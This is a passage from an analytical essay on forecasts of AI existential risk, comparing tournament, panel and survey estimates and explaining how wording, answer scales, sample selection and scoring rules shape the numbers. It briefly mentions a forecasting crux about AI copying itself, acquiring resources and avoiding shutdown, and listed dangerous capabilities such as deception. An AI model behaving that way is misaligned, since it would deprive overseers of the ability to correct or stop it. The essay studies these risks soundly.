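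The medians can look more precise than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median probabilities of extinction from any cause of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. A commenter on that post noticed that the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval was only about twice the lower end. But the interval covers only the error in measuring the group's median opinion, not each forecaster's own uncertainty or any bias the group shares.

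The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 also changed when the organisers repeated the question, from 0.38% in the tournament to 0.225% in a separate survey. In the same survey, their median was 1% on the assumption that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Someone who held both of the survey's median views could give at most a 22.5% chance of such AI by 2070, since 22.5% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.225%. The superforecasters who later assessed Carlsmith's premises gave AGI a 40% chance by that date, which, combined with the 1% figure, would imply a risk of at least 0.4%.

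### Why so few people changed their minds

Despite months of discussion and payments for persuasion, few participants changed their minds. On extinction from engineered pathogens, the groups moved apart. The superforecasters' median estimate fell about tenfold between the two surveys, while the biology experts' median rose slightly. The organisers had kept that question out of the discussions, so the shift is weak evidence about the effect of argument. Only 7 of the 14 biology experts answered the final survey, so their median may have risen partly because of who dropped out.

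Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one described hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comments were adequate for such a complex subject and would have preferred calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so many of the people best placed to explain a technical argument had left by the end.

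Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. If participants had weighed the evidence methodically, their forecasts should have moved closer together, but people may instead look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Karger and colleagues support this with the finding that participants strongly convinced of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

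This pattern fits the explanation, but it would also appear if these participants were right. Someone who thinks that AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans has no reason to give unusual forecasts for the next two years. Their overestimates of other people's forecasts are better evidence of a mistake, but they could be wrong about how many people agree with them and still be right about AI.

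People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Part of each estimate therefore seems to come from a general outlook rather than the details of the particular danger. This outlook could be a temperamental bias or a considered view about how well societies cope with disasters. Either way, averaging estimates from people with similar outlooks won't remove its effect. The experts and superforecasters probably differed in outlook, since 42% of the experts and only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

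Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This is a reason to take low estimates more seriously if skill at predicting opinions also indicates skill at predicting the world. Hadshar mentions some evidence that it does over short periods, but nobody knows whether this extends to the end of the century. People whose views are close to the average may also find the average easier to guess, whether or not it is correct.

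### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had taken part in the tournament and had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Because the organisers chose people by their known or expected views, the two groups were certain to start far apart, and the results cannot show how common either view is.

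The participants spent eight weeks on a single disagreement. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Most of the sceptics also attended sessions with specialists in AI risk.

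The panelists estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The definition excludes a future in which humans permanently lose power but live in material comfort, which Carlsmith would count as an existential catastrophe.

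| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI risk. One had looked more closely at how often other species went extinct after humans arose. Estimates also varied widely within each side. The highest estimate among the sceptics was 20,000 times the lowest, while the two sides' medians differ by a factor of about 170.

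Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding does not seem to explain the gap. The two sides also gave similar probabilities that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

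They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people. The sides also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to warnings.

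The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. That ratio of about 30 is much smaller than the ratio for existential catastrophe, but still large.

These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each side had in effect chosen a reference class, but neither class settles the question. The pattern of slow change comes from a world without machines more capable than people. And the mammals had no part in designing or testing humans, whereas people design and test AI systems for their own benefit.

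The two sides came much closer on a question about the next thousand years. The concerned participants' median probability for at least one of several severe outcomes from AI was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. This question covered a wider set of events as well as a longer period, because the outcomes included a halving of the population and very low human well-being. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. The sceptics may have considered existential catastrophe a small part of this wider risk, or expected most of the danger to come later.

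### Which discoveries would change people's minds

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and might change people's estimates. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four of the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

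Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples to show how informative the better questions were. In the first, a concerned participant puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. In the second, a sceptic starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming development. Their estimate would rise to about 3.4% if it happened and fall to about 0.4% if it did not. Both people would have learned something, but the sceptic's estimate after the alarming development would still be well below the concerned participant's estimate after the reassuring one.

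The two sides also wanted different evidence. The questions that the concerned participants found most informative were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Neither side cared much about the often-discussed near-term economic effects of AI.

One highly informative question for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Forecasters can reasonably learn from people whose judgement they trust, since those people may have noticed something new, but this also means that their estimates are not independent.

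### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's later work uses a larger panel and repeats the exercise more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields who make forecasts every month. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

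| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' median is five times higher in the rapid scenario for both 2050 and 2100. Forecasters on both sides of the debate said that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But the fivefold difference does not measure how much safer the world would be if governments slowed AI down, because a world where progress happens to be slow may differ in other ways from one where governments slowed it, such as how hard the technical problems are.

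The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 with rapid progress. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each expert, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. The risk from other causes is similar in both cases, at about 5 percentage points with rapid progress (15% minus AI's 10%) and a little under 5 with slow progress (if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%).

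These shares depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. If an attacker used AI to design a pathogen, one expert might count the deaths under AI and another might not. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial.

The outcome and end date match those in the 2022 tournament, so we can compare the numbers. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% and its superforecasters gave 2.13%. The 2026 experts' medians for the two scenarios were 2%, just below the superforecasters' figure, and 10%, so any weighted average of them would be below 12%. This suggests that the tournament's experts were at the high end of expert opinion. It doesn't show that experts became less worried as AI advanced, because the two studies recruited different people.

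### The Delphi study and the researcher survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and seeing others' reasons can correct misunderstandings, but neither removes a bias that most of the panel shares. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030.

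They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if current practice didn't change. If governments and companies took practical measures, five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, would still be above 10%, and all 24 would be above 5%. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, the highest probability without such measures was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, which means AI that can cause mass harm through, for example, deception, weapons development or copying itself.

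These numbers are far higher than the 2026 panel's 1% by 2030, but they describe much smaller events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the threshold as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so an event could count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study while costing less than a single hurricane. The article also mentions the tournament's 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that figure is for a different outcome and time horizon, so it neither supports nor contradicts the Delphi results.

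The 2026 panel also answered a question that allows a better comparison, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 and, if such an event happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which together imply about 16% by 2031. The panel's threshold for deaths is much lower than the Delphi study's, and its question covers every kind of AI-driven event. Yet the Delphi experts gave a higher probability to dangerous capabilities alone, over a slightly shorter period.

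Part of the explanation may be that the Delphi experts assessed 24 risks separately. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance and the other six had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 = 89%.

Few of the experts would probably accept this conclusion. The risks overlap heavily, since one cyberattack could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon, so the total implied by their estimates could be much lower. But people may also give a moderate probability to each item on a list without considering what the whole list implies. The Delphi study is better evidence about which risks experts consider most serious than about the total, though opinions varied widely on that question too. Only 26.8% of the experts put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top three concerns.

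In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This view about policy cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could support a slowdown because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 20% could oppose one for fear that less careful developers would take the lead.

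### What persistent disagreement implies

The table compares the panels' estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100. It therefore leaves out the 2023 follow-up, which also counted collapse, and the 2026 panel, whose threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity.

| Panel | AI | Engineered pathogens | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% | 1% | 6% |
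| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 1% |

The estimates from the conference participants and the tournament's experts differ by less than a factor of two for AI and by a factor of two for pathogens. But this agreement is weak support for the estimates, because both groups included many people who already had a strong interest in existential risk. The superforecasters' much lower estimates show how much the result can depend on who is on the panel.

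In 2023 the concerned group's estimate was still 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, which are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830. Moving a sceptic to the concerned group's position would take evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The alarming development in Rosenberg and colleagues' example, which takes a sceptic from 1% to 3.4%, multiplies the odds by about 3.5. It would take more than four independent findings of that strength to close the gap, and the sceptic thought even one of them unlikely.

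Both sides were informed, thoughtful and willing to listen, yet their estimates remained more than a factor of 100 apart. They argued for a long time and understood each other well, so evidence that decisively favoured one side would probably have moved more people. The lack of movement suggests that the evidence available in 2023 was too weak to overcome different starting beliefs, though stubbornness may also have played a part. The disagreement does not imply that the truth lies in the middle, or that both estimates are equally reasonable.

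Averaging the two sides' estimates does not solve this problem, because the result depends almost entirely on how much the reader trusts the concerned group and which average they choose. Equal weights give a simple average of about 10%, halfway between 20% and 0.12%. Giving the concerned group a tenth of the weight lowers it to about 2%, and the geometric mean of the odds is 1.7% even with equal weights. A better forecasting record would be a reason to trust one group more, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 short-term questions whose answers are now known.

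## How wording, answer scales and choice of respondents change the number

Two surveys can produce different estimates even if the people in them hold the same beliefs. The number also depends on how the question is worded, the answer format and who agrees to reply. Researchers can measure some of these effects by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. For other effects, we know at most the likely direction.

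### Percentages and odds

The largest measured effect comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The institute recruited 912 college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, through an online platform. When it asked for percentages, their median estimates fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. It later asked the same people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", and this time it also showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

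| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The experiment changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about this. One argued that people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other rare events, and percentages used mostly for chances between 5% and 95%. Another thought that a list full of rare events would itself lower people's answers, and suggested showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds.

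*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, describes a further test in which the researchers removed the rarest example from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number left. They seem to have meant "extremely unlikely" rather than any particular probability. The same could be true of many who answered 2%.

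The answer scale changed the ratio between the two estimates much less than it changed the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes on the percentage scale and 50% on the other scale. A survey like this may therefore be better evidence of which dangers people think are more likely than of how likely any of them is.

This sample also had trouble with large numbers. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, reports that the median respondent expected only 9 billion more people ever to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that total in the early 2090s. Yet the same group gave extinction by 2100 a 5% chance, and its median date for extinction was 2500.

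Someone involved in designing the tournament expected the second format to change experts' and superforecasters' answers less, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. In 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried that format on either group. A smaller effect could still be very large. If the format lowered the superforecasters' estimate for AI by a factor of only 1,000, that estimate would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

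AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends a large survey of AI researchers, gives two reasons to doubt that experts who answer 5% believe the risk is tiny. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Also, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers compared with those who had not.

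The first argument deals with rounding, but people can also attach a large number to a vague feeling that something is unlikely. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist and put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 15%. The second argument is stronger, although people who find AI alarming are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

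Reference events can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One example proves little, but researchers can test different formats in the same way, using rare events whose frequency they know.

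Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. A comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* proposes using such a test to exclude forecasters who handle small probabilities badly, or to give them less weight. But people who estimate lightning deaths well may not estimate extinction well, since extinction has no base rate. The second format would probably lower experts' estimates, but nobody knows by how much or whether the lower estimates would be more accurate.

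### Three versions of one question

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each researcher received one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What the question asked about | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% |
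| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. Mentioning a specific mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. However, the doubling exaggerates the difference between the groups. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next. Of those who read the second version, 51.4% gave at least 10%, just enough to make 10% the median.

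Adding a 100-year deadline did not change the median. Perhaps the researchers expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

The first version had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. Both figures describe the same 1,321 answers. To see how this can happen, imagine ten researchers who answer

0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%.

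The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162%, so the mean is 16.2%, and almost three-quarters of it comes from the two most worried people. If the four lowest answers were really 1 in 30 million, the median would stay the same and the mean would fall only to 16.0%. So confusion about tiny probabilities changes these averages much only if it also affects people who give answers like 5% or 40%.

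*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar gap between median and mean in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, who gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome a median probability of 2% and a mean of 7%. The median was two and a half times as high in 2023, though the wording had also changed. Comparing the 2019 median with the 2023 mean would make the rise in concern look eightfold.

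News reports often shorten the outcome in the 2023 survey to "extinction", which makes the risk of extinction look higher than the respondents may have believed. AI Impacts acknowledges that the survey does not show how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment. Some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, so the share for extinction may be low.

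Wording had an even clearer effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the two achievements seem nearly the same. The second group had first considered specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

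Answers also depended on whether researchers were asked for a year or a probability. Those who named the year in which the first milestone would become 50% likely put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Earlier surveys found the same pattern, and nobody knows which version is more accurate.

These dates affect estimates of catastrophe. Someone who expects a 10% risk of catastrophe once machines can do everything would estimate the risk by 2100 at between 5% and 10% with the 2047 date, and below 5% with the 2116 date. But wording cannot explain all disagreement about AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definitions and data.

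### Listing the causes

Researchers can ask people for the total risk of extinction, or ask about AI, pathogens, nuclear war and other causes separately and sum the answers. The second method tends to give a higher total, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. A list reminds people of causes they had overlooked, and small overestimates of each item add up. The effect should be largest for long lists, such as the 24 risks in the 2025 Delphi study. Its size for existential risk is unknown, since none of the surveys described here randomly assigned people to the two methods.

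Showing people the probabilities of the separate causes can have the opposite effect. Suppose an event can happen in six mutually exclusive ways, each with a 10% chance. Its total probability is 60%, but six low numbers may make it seem unlikely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. The direction of the error depends partly on whether respondents estimate the probability of each cause themselves or are given it.

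### Who enters the field, who is invited and who replies

People choose their work partly because of what they believe. Someone convinced that AI will destroy humanity may decide not to build it, which would make AI researchers less worried, on average, than other people who know as much. Someone who thinks the danger is small is unlikely to spend a career studying existential risk, so specialists in that subject are probably more worried. The sizes of these effects are unknown, and both would remain even if everyone in each field answered the survey.

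Organisers also shape the sample when they decide whom to invite. The tournament's organisers contacted laboratories, companies and think tanks and asked their professional networks to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Karger called the resulting experts a convenience sample, meaning that they were available and willing, not randomly selected. Forty-two percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, which suggests that their estimates were higher than those of experts in general, because that movement pays unusual attention to existential risk.

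Some people's decisions not to take part may have had the opposite effect. Karger thought that the most worried experts might have preferred to spend their time reducing the risks, which would lower the experts' median. Three superforecasters told him they were not interested because they considered the risks negligible, so the superforecasters' median may be too high. If both guesses are right, the true gap between the two groups is wider than the tournament found, unless the effective altruists' influence was strong enough to outweigh these effects.

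One commenter suspected that experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. They suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields to do the same amount of work, to see how much of the experts' concern is explained by the kind of person who volunteers.

The AI Impacts survey avoided some of these problems. The team wrote to every researcher from the six venues for whom it could find contact details, around 20,000 people. It offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", but only about 15% responded. If everyone else considered the risk negligible, the median for the whole profession would be close to zero.

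AI Impacts gives good reasons to think the bias is much smaller than this. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so not many people left on seeing the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as the whole group.

Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in those effects. Even if all of them gave the highest answers and took part only because they were worried, removing them would leave the median at 5%, because the new median would fall at about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was also 5%. The mean is much more sensitive to who responds. In the example of ten researchers, removing the one who answered 80% leaves the median at 5% but lowers the mean from 16.2% to 9.1%.

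The known differences in response rates do not all bias the estimate in the same direction. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often but gave higher estimates of the risk. The direction of the remaining bias is therefore unknown, though its effect on the median is probably small.

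Self-selection is much stronger at a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the talk. Their median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median.

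Not all of this difference comes from who attended. People who took the Harvard survey were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which would tend to raise their estimates. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023. Respondents had to choose one of seven ranges. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone who put the risk at 4% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1 in 30 million.

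Several surveys also asked, in the same words, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which makes their results easier to compare. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of American voters in 2023. Some opinions may have changed by 2026, but the gap of more than 50 percentage points between the two Harvard groups probably mainly reflects who chose to attend the talk.

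After the talk, the median moved up to the range from 60% to 80%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median appeared to rise by 20 percentage points because it could only jump from one range to the next. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Soares and his co-author on the study note that some may have felt social pressure to do so. The talk affected newcomers most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

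### Asking more carefully

A careful survey writer would specify one outcome, one date and the conditions that respondents should assume. For example, they could ask for the probability that fewer than 5,000 people will be alive at the end of 2100, mainly because of AI, if governments respond to warnings as the respondent expects. They would also state whether a pandemic counts if someone used AI to design the pathogen. Permanent disempowerment would need a separate question and its own definition.

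The organisers could then randomly vary the features that might distort the answers. Some people would give percentages and others odds, but both groups would see the same mix of common and rare events as examples. Some would estimate the total risk before the separate causes, and others would do the reverse. The organisers could also show respondents what their answers implied, such as the total across all causes, and let them revise their answers. The published results should include the full range of answers along with the median and the mean.

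The organisers would also have to choose the population before sending invitations, keep the invitations vague about the topic and report how many people declined. AI Impacts suggests paying some of those invited much more than the usual $50. If the extra money brought in more people and they gave lower probabilities, the original survey probably overstated the profession's concern.

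## Whether a forecasting record shows whose estimate to trust

Better surveys would remove some distortions, but readers would still have to choose between one panel's estimate of 3% and another's of 0.38%. For ordinary forecasts, they could check who has been right before. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinction, so readers have to rely on records from other questions, which help only if skill at those questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

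### Grading a forecast

Forecasting researchers mostly use two scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

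For example, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows how each forecast scores, and how it would have scored if AI had failed.

| Forecast | Brier, gold | Brier, no gold | Logarithmic, gold | Logarithmic, no gold |
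|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 | −3.77 | −0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.0074 | −2.45 | −0.09 |

The experts scored better under both rules, but one question is little evidence of skill. If the true chance was 8.6%, the superforecasters' mistaken forecast had a 91.4% chance of scoring better than the correct one. Luck matters less over many questions, and under either rule people get the best average score by stating what they really believe.

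The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most for tiny probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of one in a million gets 1.00, which is hardly worse. Under the logarithmic rule, the same forecasts score −4.6 and −13.8, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

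Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
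| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These ratios multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the four questions were independent. But all four depended on how fast AI would improve, so the experts' record is closer to one good forecast than to four.

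The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress may not reflect a better understanding of AI. In climate technology, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may simply tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

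Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule's success is no reason to trust it about extinction, because a forecaster who gives every catastrophe a probability of zero has a perfect record until the first one occurs.

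The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a reader can't use the accuracy scores to choose between the high and low estimates of extinction.

A real link between skill and low risk estimates could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose that true skill correlates with low risk estimates at 0.3, and that scores on these questions correlate with true skill at only 0.4. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Even with all 169 participants, that would not be statistically significant, since the threshold is about 0.15. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether AGI exists by then. The experts put the probability of that at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

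### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

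Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that earlier that summer top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one within the year. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most people, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

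People who worry about AI risk often expect rapid progress, and this record supports them on that point. It does not show how dangerous advanced AI will be, which is what the sceptics and the concerned participants mainly disagreed about in 2023.

Someone who accepted the 2026 panel's estimates, and who raised the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 70% after reading Todd's review, would raise their overall estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 4.4% to 7.6%. That is less than a doubling, whereas the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned participants differed by a factor of about 170.

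Todd's review also contains some support for the sceptics. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. This fits the sceptics' view that the world changes slowly even when technology changes quickly, although the effects may just be delayed.

### Overestimates of rare events

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions very different from extinction. The original tournaments asked about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely, such as whether a government would fall. Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, discusses this limit with two colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), a reply to criticism from Taleb and others. They expect the benefits of choosing and training good forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer,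 but they don't know how rare an event must be before the benefits disappear, because nobody has tested this.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a track record cannot show whether someone habitually overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions, with the true probabilities in each set spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make on the order of 100 million forecasts for there to be a 95% chance that F's logarithmic score is better. With the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion.

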